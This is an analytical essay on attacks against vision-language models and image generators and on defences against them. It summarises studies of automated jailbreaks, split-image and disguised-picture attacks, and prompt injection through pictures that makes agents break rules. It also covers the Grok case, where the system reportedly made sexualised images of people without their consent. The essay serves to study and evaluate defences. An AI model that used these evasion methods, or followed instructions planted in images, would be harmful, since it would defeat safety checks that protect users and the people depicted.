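*IDEATOR* (2024) automates a malicious user. One VLM acts as the attacker and writes both a request and a description of a picture. An image generator draws the picture, the target VLM receives it with the request, and the attacking VLM reads the reply and tries again. The attacker has only black-box access to the target. It keeps a history of earlier rounds, but the target receives only the current one.

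In the main test, MiniGPT-4 was both attacker and target, and Stable Diffusion 3, an open generator, made the images. The attack succeeded on 94% of 100 AdvBench requests, compared with 35% for plain requests. The researchers checked the answers by hand and counted only those that were harmful, relevant and actionable, which is a stricter standard than most automatic judges use. But the attack had up to 21 attempts per request, three rounds for each of seven approaches, so repetition may explain part of the gain.

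The saved pictures and requests also worked on other models. They succeeded 82% of the time on a version of LLaVA, compared with 7% for plain requests. The rates were 88% and 12% on InstructBLIP, and 75% and 16% on Chameleon. The text changed along with the pictures, so these figures don't show how much the generator contributed.

An attacker who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer doesn't have to worry about the generator refusing. In *DMN*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used commercial generators, which can refuse. They asked for the pictures indirectly, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Nano Banana drew 90% to 97% of them on the first try. An earlier method with more direct requests got 34% to 51%.

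Xu and colleagues then sent ten VLMs several images at once, with one attempt per request. On SafeBench, success ranged from 81.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 95.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judged by GPT-4. The generated images were only one of the attack's three parts. If the generator refused five times in a row, the researchers continued with a placeholder.

If an image generator refuses to make a picture for the attack, the attacker can easily switch to another generator or find a photograph. The picture may also be harmless on its own. A threat model should therefore list a generator used this way among the attacker's tools and judge harm by what the VLM writes.

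### When the VLM's text becomes a picture

Suppose an app lets people upload a photograph and ask for a funnier version. A VLM reads the photograph and the request and writes a description y, which a generator then draws as the picture z. Let F(y) = 1 if the description passes a text filter. The attack succeeds if

F(y) = 1 and H(z, r) = 1

Both can be true at once. Sometimes the harm appears only when a viewer combines harmless parts, as with the road sign outside the care home. The generator may also add something that the text left open. For example, "a thief running out of a shop" doesn't mention the thief's ethnicity, but the generator has to give the thief a face. If it draws someone from the same minority every time, the pictures together demean that minority, and no text filter could have detected this from the description.

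Conversely, a vile description can produce a harmless picture if the generator can't draw the content described. A success rate measured on y can therefore be lower or higher than the rate for z.

Many apps also give the generator the original photograph, i, to edit. The picture is then z = G(y, i), and a filter that reads only y cannot detect whose face is in i.

If different companies run the two models, each has only part of the evidence.

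| Company | What it can see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the VLM | The request, the photograph, the conversation and the description | The finished picture, if it goes straight to the user |
| Runs the generator | The description, the finished picture and, for an edit, the photograph | The request and conversation behind the description |

Each company should refuse on the evidence it has. If a user writes that the picture is meant to humiliate a classmate, only the VLM's company sees that sentence, so it should refuse the request. The generator's company should refuse harmful descriptions and withhold harmful pictures. It can't assume that a VLM has already screened the requests, because other customers may write descriptions themselves. The VLM's company shouldn't rely on the generator either, because the operator may later switch to an open generator that has no filters.

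Often a third company builds the app and pays for both models. It can see everything from the request to the picture, so it is in the best position to make the final decision. But it is also the most likely to assume that its suppliers have dealt with the problem.

### What gets through the chain?

Suppose the VLM complies with 60% of harmful requests, a prompt filter passes 50% of the resulting descriptions, and an image filter passes 30% of the pictures. Assume also that the generator always draws what the description asks for. If the stages make their mistakes independently, the share of requests that produce a harmful picture is

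0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09

So 9% get through. A user who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61% chance of at least one success.

But the stages will probably make mistakes on many of the same requests. A subtle request is more likely to get past the VLM, and its description and picture are also likely to be subtle. The share of requests that get through could range from zero, if the mistakes overlapped as little as possible, to 30%, if every request whose picture would pass the image filter also passed the earlier stages.

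A more realistic example has two equally common kinds of request. The average for each stage is the same as before.

| Requests | VLM complies | Prompt filter passes | Image filter passes | Success in one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle half | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | 98.8% |
| Blatant half | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| All requests | 60% | 50% | 30% | 18.3% | 52.3% |

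The overlap raises the success rate for a single attempt from 9% to 18.3% but lowers the rate for ten attempts from 61% to 52.3%, because repeating the blatant requests barely raises their success rate. Multiplying the three averages would therefore underestimate the danger from a single attempt and overestimate the danger from ten.

These figures assume that each attempt starts from the beginning. If the app lets a user redraw a description that has already passed the prompt filter, each new picture has to pass only the image filter. If each picture has a 30% chance of passing, ten redraws would give a 97% chance that at least one gets through.

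### Three tests of finished pictures

Three studies evaluate the generated picture itself. *Beyond Visual Safety* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that can both read and draw. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts that are harmless alone but offensive or alarming together. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tests PAST2HARM, an attack that automatically rewords requests.

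| | *Beyond Visual Safety* (January) | Multi-concept study (April) | PAST2HARM (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Text and a picture | Text and, in some tests, one or two harmless pictures | Text, over up to eight turns |
| Systems | GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13, including FLUX.1 and GPT-image-2 | GPT-image-2, Gemini Nano Banana Pro and Stable Diffusion XL |
| Success rate | 98.2% and 95.5% | 98.4% on FLUX.1; 84% on GPT-image-2 with text alone | 56%, 69% and 88% |
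| Judge | Two VLMs | A classifier built for the study | GPT-4o |

None of the three evaluates a VLM, a prompt filter and an image filter on the same requests, so they can't provide real figures for the example above.

Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5 would draw some kinds of violence, discrimination and illegal activity when asked directly, and they argue that earlier studies had counted such pictures as successful attacks. For their own tests, they chose 110 requests on subjects such as gun violence and drug use, all of which GPT-5 refused when asked directly. The attack succeeded on 108 of them. (The abstract gives 98.21%, which isn't a possible share of 110.) Two text-only attacks succeeded on less than 4%.

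The evidence against Gemini is weaker because the researchers chose requests that GPT-5 had refused. One of the text attacks succeeded on 55% of these requests with Gemini, so Gemini's refusals were probably weaker from the start. The two judges agreed on every picture, but they could both have made the same mistake.

It is also unclear how much the attacker gains. To prepare the attack, Yu and colleagues used an open generator to draw the forbidden scene, then disguised the picture and gave it to the target. The attacker already has a harmful picture before contacting GPT-5. Using GPT-5 produces more pictures, perhaps of better quality, and embarrasses OpenAI. The study is good evidence that GPT-5's refusals can fail, but weaker evidence that the failure makes new harm possible.

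The attacker in the multi-concept study doesn't need to disguise anything. Zhang, Liang and colleagues assume a user who makes one ordinary request and never mentions anything forbidden. Their 51 pairs include a syringe with white powder, which suggests drug use. An attack succeeds only if the picture contains both things and the combination is harmful, so a generator that leaves out the syringe doesn't count as having drawn something harmful. The success rate is

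P(both drawn) × P(harmful, given that both are drawn)

For GPT-image-2, this separates two very different reasons for failure:

| What the attacker supplies | Both things drawn | Harmful, if both drawn | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88% | 96% | 84% |
| Two pictures to combine | 86% | 77% | 67% |
| One picture and a request to add something | 41% | 73% | 30% |

Editing looks far safer than text mainly because the system often failed to draw both things. Older generators looked safer for the same reason. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both things in just under half of its pictures. About 85% of those were harmful, but it produced a harmful combination in only 41% of cases overall. Zhang, Liang and colleagues conclude that generators become more exposed to this problem as they get better at following instructions.

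FLUX.1's success rate of nearly 100% is largely a result of how the researchers chose the test requests. They had FLUX.1 draw each candidate and kept only those for which it drew the right things and reviewers confirmed that the picture had the intended meaning. The other generators weren't used to select requests, so their results are better evidence.

Some of the pairs are also debatable. The study treats a child and an arcade as underage gambling, but children often go to arcades. If the classifier learned to treat any picture with both as harmful, the measured success rate would be high even for innocent pictures. Three experts reviewed the material and substantially agreed on the labels, but an ordinary viewer still might not be offended.

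PAST2HARM reports different success rates for the same systems. The abstract gives 67% on GPT-image-2, 83% on Gemini and 100% on Stable Diffusion XL. The detailed results for eight turns are 56%, 69% and 88%, and another comparison gives 65.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. The detailed results are the safest to use, because they state the number of turns and cover all three systems.

They also show that repeated attempts were not independent. On GPT-image-2, success rose from 26% within two turns to 56% within eight. If each pair of turns had been an independent attempt with a 26% chance, eight turns would have reached 70%. Success was also lower than independent attempts would give on Gemini (69% instead of 85%) and Stable Diffusion XL (88% instead of 96%). Some requests were evidently much harder than others, as in the example with subtle and blatant requests. The detailed results compare rewordings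 but leave out the plain request, so part of the success may not have required an attack.

Mukhopadhyay compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 outputs with those of two people and found strong agreement. But the 100 requests came from a list designed for text, and some were for instructions. Mukhopadhyay did not consistently find detailed procedures in the pictures, so a picture about bomb-making could count as a success even if it didn't show how to make a bomb. A fake newspaper page about a politician can do damage without such detail, as soon as someone shares it.

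GPT-image-2 appears in both studies, and it did worse against a single request that combined ordinary elements into something harmful (84%) than against eight turns of PAST2HARM (56%). The studies used different judges and requests, but a plausible reason for the gap is that training a model to refuse forbidden subjects doesn't help much when the request contains none.

### The person in the picture

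All three studies could judge a picture without knowing who was in it. That isn't possible when someone uses a generator to undress a real person in a photograph. The person depicted sends nothing to the system and receives nothing from it, and may not know that the picture exists. Whether they consented also matters, so the harm criterion becomes

H(z, d, c)

where d is the person depicted and c records whether they agreed. The same picture of someone in a bikini could be an advertisement that the model posed for or an attempt to humiliate a colleague. No image filter can read consent from the pixels.

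The risk to the person depicted also depends on the total number of attempts by all users. If 100 users each try once to make such a picture of the same politician, and 9% of attempts succeed, the expected number of pictures is nine. Limiting each user to one attempt would therefore do little to protect the politician.

The best-known case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that has an account on his social network, X. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X after reports that people had used the Grok account to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

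The research group AI Forensics studied pictures from posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), more than half showed people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini estimated the ages, and the figures don't show who had consented, so they are a better measure of what people asked Grok for than of abuse.

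In this case the user is malicious and the picture may be an innocent person's holiday photograph, which is the reverse of visual prompt injection. The users may also not have needed a jailbreak. If Grok made these pictures when users simply asked, a threat model limited to jailbreaks would not have covered the case.

X blamed the users, promising consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom is examining the platform's own duties, which include assessing risks before major changes, preventing people from seeing illegal intimate images and removing them quickly. Ofcom was also looking into xAI's role, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

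The users who asked for these pictures are plainly responsible, but that doesn't excuse the companies. Unlike the two companies in the earlier table, X and xAI could hardly say they lacked access to the other half of the evidence, since people both requested and shared the pictures through an account on X. X later announced limits on Grok's image tool, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made such pictures after being told that the subject had not consented. In that test, c was no longer hidden, because the user had typed it. Ofcom had not announced a final decision when it gave an update in October 2026.

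The outcry also led the EU to ban AI systems that generate sexual or intimate pictures of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it covers tools built to make such material, services without sufficient protections against it, and people who deliberately use AI to make it. A provider can therefore be covered even if its generator has other uses.

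Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, which gives the person depicted a role they don't have in the software. The European Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Products in which one company runs the VLM and another runs the generator would be a good subject for comments.

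The person depicted must show that they are identifiable, for example by their face or name, which the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues is too demanding. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would instead require whoever makes or shares the picture to prove consent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). An image generator would then have to refuse requests whenever consent is unknown. This would prevent some people from making lawful edits of their own photographs, but that seems a small loss, since the person in the photograph cannot object before the system generates the picture.

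On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the ban.

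## Which defences fit which threat model?

The EU ban covers services that lack sufficient protections, but which protections are sufficient depends on whom they have to stop. Suppose a company filters its model's text output. If a malicious user hides a request for poison instructions in a picture, the filter detects the instructions in the model's answer and blocks them. But if an honest user uploads a share-price chart that a stranger has altered, as in the work on self-interpreting images, the model describes a falling share as promising. The filter lets this answer through because its text looks harmless.

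The company could add a defence against small pixel changes, which might protect the chart if the changes are small enough. The defence won't help if the stranger adds a line of readable text, because a model that interprets charts has to read the text in them.

The table shows what a check can do in each of five places.

| Where the check sits | Against a malicious user | Against a third-party attacker |
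|---|---|---|
| Input picture | Can catch a forbidden request written in a picture, but the user can try another picture | Can catch computed noise, but may not tell a planted instruction from an ordinary sign |
| Inside the model | Can strengthen refusals, unless the user runs their own copy | Can reduce the effect of noise, but a refusal doesn't help if the answer looks harmless |
| Output text | Can catch dangerous answers however the user hid the request | Can catch abuse, but usually misses a slanted or false answer |
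| Generated picture | Can catch forbidden subjects, but can't see consent | Can catch forbidden subjects that an honest user never asked for |
| Action | Can limit what the user does with tools, but can't stop them reading an answer | Can block a forbidden email or payment, but can't protect a person who believes a false answer |

A defence that tests well in any of these places may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind. Every check also has drawbacks for people with ordinary requests.

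### Detecting a tampered picture

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, built a detector for both kinds of attacker. It gives each picture two scores. The first uses a Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine detail, because tampering can disturb the balance between them. For the second, the detector hides 99% of the picture at random, repeats this 50 times, and measures how the image encoder's output changes. It compares that change with the average for 32 known malicious pictures. The combined score is

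S = α × S_Fourier + (1 − α) × S_encoder

where α sets the weight of the first score.

On two open models, the detector's AUROC was between 94.9% and 96.0% for self-interpreting images and for jailbreak pictures made with Qi and colleagues' method. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The Fourier score alone, which needs no access to the model, reached about 87%.

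A detector that examines the picture suits the altered share-price chart well, because its result doesn't depend on whether an optimistic answer counts as harmful.

AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms. Suppose an operator sets the detector to catch 95% of tampered pictures, and it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one picture in 1,000 is tampered with, 100,000 uploads would produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The 5% is invented, and the real rate could be higher or lower. The test with self-interpreting images used only 25 clean pictures, too few for a precise estimate.

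Zhong and colleagues also chose a different α for each type of attack, although an operator wouldn't know which type to expect. This matters little, because using an α of 0.1 for both types would have lowered one of the LLaVA results by less than half a point.

A more serious gap is that the tested attackers didn't adapt to the detector. Someone with the encoder's weights could look for pixel changes that fool the model and keep the detector's score low. The tests also didn't cover readable text. The paper's example of a third-party attack is a CV picture with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate for an interview. A candidate who wrote that instruction in small print would leave no computed noise to detect.

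### When the attacker learns about the filter

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid and Dasu, 2026) tests what happens when a malicious user adapts to an input check. The user first cuts a harmful picture into three strips and uploads them as separate images. On one set of requests, this raised the success rate from 8.8% to 41.9% on GPT-5.2 and from 17.8% to 62.9% on Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta.

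The models understood the strips but were less likely to refuse. In a test with 500 requests, Llama-4-Scout always received three pieces, and only the way the harmful content was split among them changed. The estimated probability of refusal was about 83% when one piece held all the harmful content and about 44% when all three shared it. In both cases, the model could say what the pieces showed together more than 90% of the time.

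One defence is a program that recognises strips of the same picture and joins them before the model sees them. This cut the attack's success rate on Llama-4-Scout to 15.0%. The researchers then adapted the attack to use whole, harmless-looking pictures, changed by at most 16/255 so that the encoder represented each one like a strip of the harmful picture. The program found no strips to join, and the success rate rose to 60.5%.

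That version required the model's weights, but another used 500 queries to the target instead and succeeded 55.7% of the time. The input filter on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 rejected the plain strips, but the disguised ones still jailbroke the model.

A stricter filter joins all the pictures in a request, whether or not they belong together, and screens the result with Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier. The next table again uses Llama-4-Scout and compares this filter with retraining the model.

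| Defence | Plain strips succeed | Disguised strips succeed | Correct on ordinary tasks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 55.7% | 79.7% | 0.84% |
| Join and screen everything | 17.2% | 6.4% | 33.1% | 8.8% |
| Retrain the model | 44.5% | 45.0% | 76.8% | 1.4% |

The strict filter makes the model nearly useless for tasks such as spotting the difference between two photographs. The 6.4% is also weak evidence of security, because the researchers had designed the disguised strips to get past the earlier filter. The 17.2% for plain strips is almost the same as the 17.8% for whole pictures with no defence, so the filter undid the advantage of splitting the picture. But Llama Guard seems to have added little protection while blocking many ordinary requests.

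### Teaching the model to refuse

The retraining in the last row extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let y⁺ be the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, and xₖ version k of the input. The training compares the new model with the old one:

Δₖ = [log P_new(y⁺ | xₖ) − log P_old(y⁺ | xₖ)] − [log P_new(y⁻ | xₖ) − log P_old(y⁻ | xₖ)]

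Δₖ is positive if the new model favours the better answer more strongly than the old one did. Rashid and Dasu use the whole picture as version 0 and add three split versions. They then minimise

L = −¼ × [log σ(βΔ₀) + log σ(βΔ₁) + log σ(βΔ₂) + log σ(βΔ₃)]

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. All four versions share the same pair of answers, so people don't have to label the split pictures separately.

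The retrained model was also more resistant to splits it hadn't seen in training. For example, the attack's success rate with two pieces in a 2:3 ratio fell from 47.3% to 31.7%. However, the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about three percentage points. It also refused roughly six more of every 1,000 ordinary requests, though that increase could be chance.

The attack still succeeds 45% of the time, so the retraining doesn't reliably stop it. More data may help, since the researchers used only 1,000 labelled examples and say commercial training typically uses 10,000 to 80,000. They don't report testing an attack designed to get around the retraining.

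This defence suits cases where a malicious user wants a forbidden answer. It does little to protect the person with the share-price chart, whose request contains nothing to refuse. Training could also teach a model to ignore a stranger's instructions, but the example pairs would have to contrast answers that serve the user with answers that serve the attacker.

### A safety prompt around the picture

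The defence in *DAVSP* changes only the input, so it doesn't require retraining the model. *DAVSP* assumes that the attacker is a malicious user who can only send queries. The defender is either a developer with full access to the model or a service provider without full access, who must prepare the defence on another model.

The defence shrinks each picture and surrounds it with a computed border 30 pixels wide. It also adds a typed safety prompt. To compute the border, the researchers first compare the model's internal activity for harmful and ordinary requests:

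v′ = average activity for harmful requests − average activity for ordinary requests

s(x) = v · h(x)

Here v is v′ scaled to length 1, h(x) is the model's activity for input x, and s(x) measures how harmful the input appears in that activity. The defence adjusts the border to raise s for harmful requests and lower it for ordinary ones, up to set limits. This is meant to make the model act on a distinction it already represents between the two kinds of request.

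The table shows how often the models resisted FigStep, the attack that writes a forbidden request in the picture, and how they scored on MME, a test of ordinary picture questions.

| Model | Defence | FigStep resisted | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 43.0% | 1,818 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Typed prompt | 44.2% | 1,538 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Typed prompt and border | 84.2% | 1,602 |
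| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 73.6% | 2,288 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Typed prompt | 96.8% | 2,096 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Typed prompt and border | 99.2% | 2,146 |

The border made a large difference on LLaVA, but on Qwen most of the effect came from the typed prompt. The typed prompt also seems to have lowered the MME scores, since adding the border recovered part of the loss. The border may still make text harder to read. On another test, Qwen's score for reading text in pictures was 67.6 without a defence, 65.2 with the typed prompt and 62.2 with both.

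The evidence is much weaker for a service provider without access to the model. A border computed on LLaVA-1.5-13B and used with three other models added only 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points to what the typed prompt achieved on FigStep. Such a provider might reasonably use the typed prompt alone.

Applying the border selectively preserves more of the model's general performance. In one test on LLaVA, the model first answered without the border and then judged whether its answer was safe. The border was applied only if the model judged the answer unsafe. Resistance was 86.8%, and the MME score stayed at 1,822. Using both defences on every request raised resistance to 94.2% but lowered the score to 1,602. Most ordinary users would prefer the selective version, though it stops fewer attacks.

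FigStep's pictures contain readable text, so this is better evidence about such text than any test with pixel noise. But the text in those pictures is a forbidden request. A sign telling AI assistants that a shop has closed doesn't ask for anything dangerous, so a defence that checks for harmful requests has nothing to detect.

The only test with computed pixel changes covered 100 requests. The model resisted 93% of them with the trained border and 81% with a random one. The attack used the model's weights, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers computed it with the trained border in place. If they didn't, the attack wasn't adaptive.

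When Azulay and colleagues replaced a dangerous object in a picture with a harmless one, the internal signal linked to refusal almost disappeared in Qwen3-VL-32B. They found signs that a related model had still inferred the dangerous object. A defence that depends on the model's internal representation of harm may therefore fail against requests disguised this way.

### Making the encoder harder to fool

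Adversarial training exposes a model to altered pictures during training so that it learns to interpret them correctly. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave LLaVA several image encoders trained this way. The next table shows how well LLaVA's captions matched human ones (higher is better). The last column gives LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in unaltered pictures.

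| Encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, the usual encoder | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| FARE, a retrained CLIP | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 31.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on altered web pictures | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 39.0% |

The attackers had the weights of each defended model, so these results are more convincing than those for a detector that the attacker doesn't know about. The best encoders also largely prevented attackers from forcing a chosen caption, an attack that almost always worked against CLIP. That test used only 25 pictures, with three target captions for each.

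AdvXLCLIP-L lowered scores slightly on ordinary captions and by about four percentage points on questions about text. Retraining the rest of the model on altered pictures helped only if the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this retraining lowered the average caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack fell to zero.

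This is a good defence for a captioning service that reads strangers' pictures if the pixel changes are small, but a malicious user doesn't have to keep them small. Malik and colleagues also report less toxic output from jailbreak pictures, though a malicious user can use other kinds of pictures too. An encoder that still reads text well will also read instructions an attacker writes in a picture.

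The researchers also tried adding random noise to the picture before an ordinary model processed it. They tested this against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies while computing the attack picture. The defence still helped considerably, with little loss of performance on unaltered pictures. However, they say it doesn't protect against fully adaptive attackers with complete access, so a company shouldn't rely on it against someone who knows the whole system.

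### Checking what the model writes

An output filter can ignore how the attacker disguised the request, because a useful answer usually has to be readable. Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small text classifier, on answers to their picture cipher. It flagged most of the answers that complied with a harmful request and rarely flagged refusals.

The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that such filters can effectively mitigate "these attacks", because this test covered only one of their four attacks and left out answers that partly complied. Refusals are also a poor test of how the filter would affect ordinary users, who would care more about whether it blocked legitimate answers about chemistry or medicine.

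The attackers in that test didn't adapt to the filter. A malicious user who knew about it could ask for the answer in a form that is hard for the filter to interpret, or split the request into parts that look harmless separately. The test therefore supports adding an output filter as one layer of defence, but doesn't show how well the filter would work against attackers who had studied it.

To protect an honest user, the filter needs the question as well as the answer. A web address is normal in an answer to "Where can I book tickets?" but suspicious in an answer to "What colour is this car?", so checking the answer against the question could catch some unwanted advertising. A slanted account of a share-price chart is harder to catch because it answers the question, and the filter would need an independent interpretation of the chart.

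### Checking a generated picture

When the output is a picture, a check on the VLM's description can miss harm that the image generator adds. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) puts the check after generation. Its threat model places a trust boundary between the client, who controls the prompts and input pictures, and the provider, who controls everything after generation. The client can adapt over many requests but can't alter the check or the delivered picture.

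The check doesn't depend on how the forbidden content got into the picture, so it can catch some harmful pictures even when an honest user uploaded a stranger's file. It does nothing about people who run an open generator on their own computers, where no provider controls the output.

ReVision uses a VLM to find unacceptable content and an editing program to replace it. Its integrity property is that the delivered picture z′ should look like the original z everywhere outside R, the region the system has chosen to edit.

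An attacker might want the defence to damage something harmless. In one of the paper's examples, when an existing editor was used to clothe a naked woman, it also altered a clothed man beside her. An attacker could exploit this weakness by requesting forbidden content next to a harmless subject, then publishing the damaged result to embarrass the provider. A success criterion that counts only forbidden pictures would record this as a successful defence.

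The property also matters to ordinary users, who don't want half of their picture repainted. In scenes with several subjects, ReVision reduced a standard measure of visible change to the background from 0.166 to 0.058, where 0 means no difference. In a human study, it reduced how often viewers could recognise the unacceptable content from 96% to 10%.

The property doesn't protect a user from a mistaken detection, though. If the system misclassifies a harmless costume as nudity and edits only the costume, it spoils the picture even though it stays within R. The VLM that performs the check could also be attacked. The provider controls that VLM, but the client influences the picture it examines, so a client could try to have an instruction for the VLM drawn into the picture. A provider should test for this before trusting the check.

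### Checking the action

An agent can cause harm without writing anything that a filter would block. For example, a picture could make an agent email the user's data to a stranger. A program that allows emails only to addresses the user has approved would block that email, whether the attacker used pixel noise or readable text.

The program has to enforce this rule outside the model, where the contents of a picture don't weaken it. Chen and colleagues' tool-call tests showed that a picture can make a model break a rule in its system prompt.

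A fixed rule works less well when the attacker wants the agent to do something it is allowed to do. The delivery company in the earlier example wants its software to cancel deliveries to shops that have closed, so a false sign triggers a permitted cancellation. The company could require a second source, such as a phone call to the shop, but this would also delay some legitimate cancellations. Asking a person to approve every action would cause similar delays, and someone who has approved fifty routine requests may not read the next one carefully.
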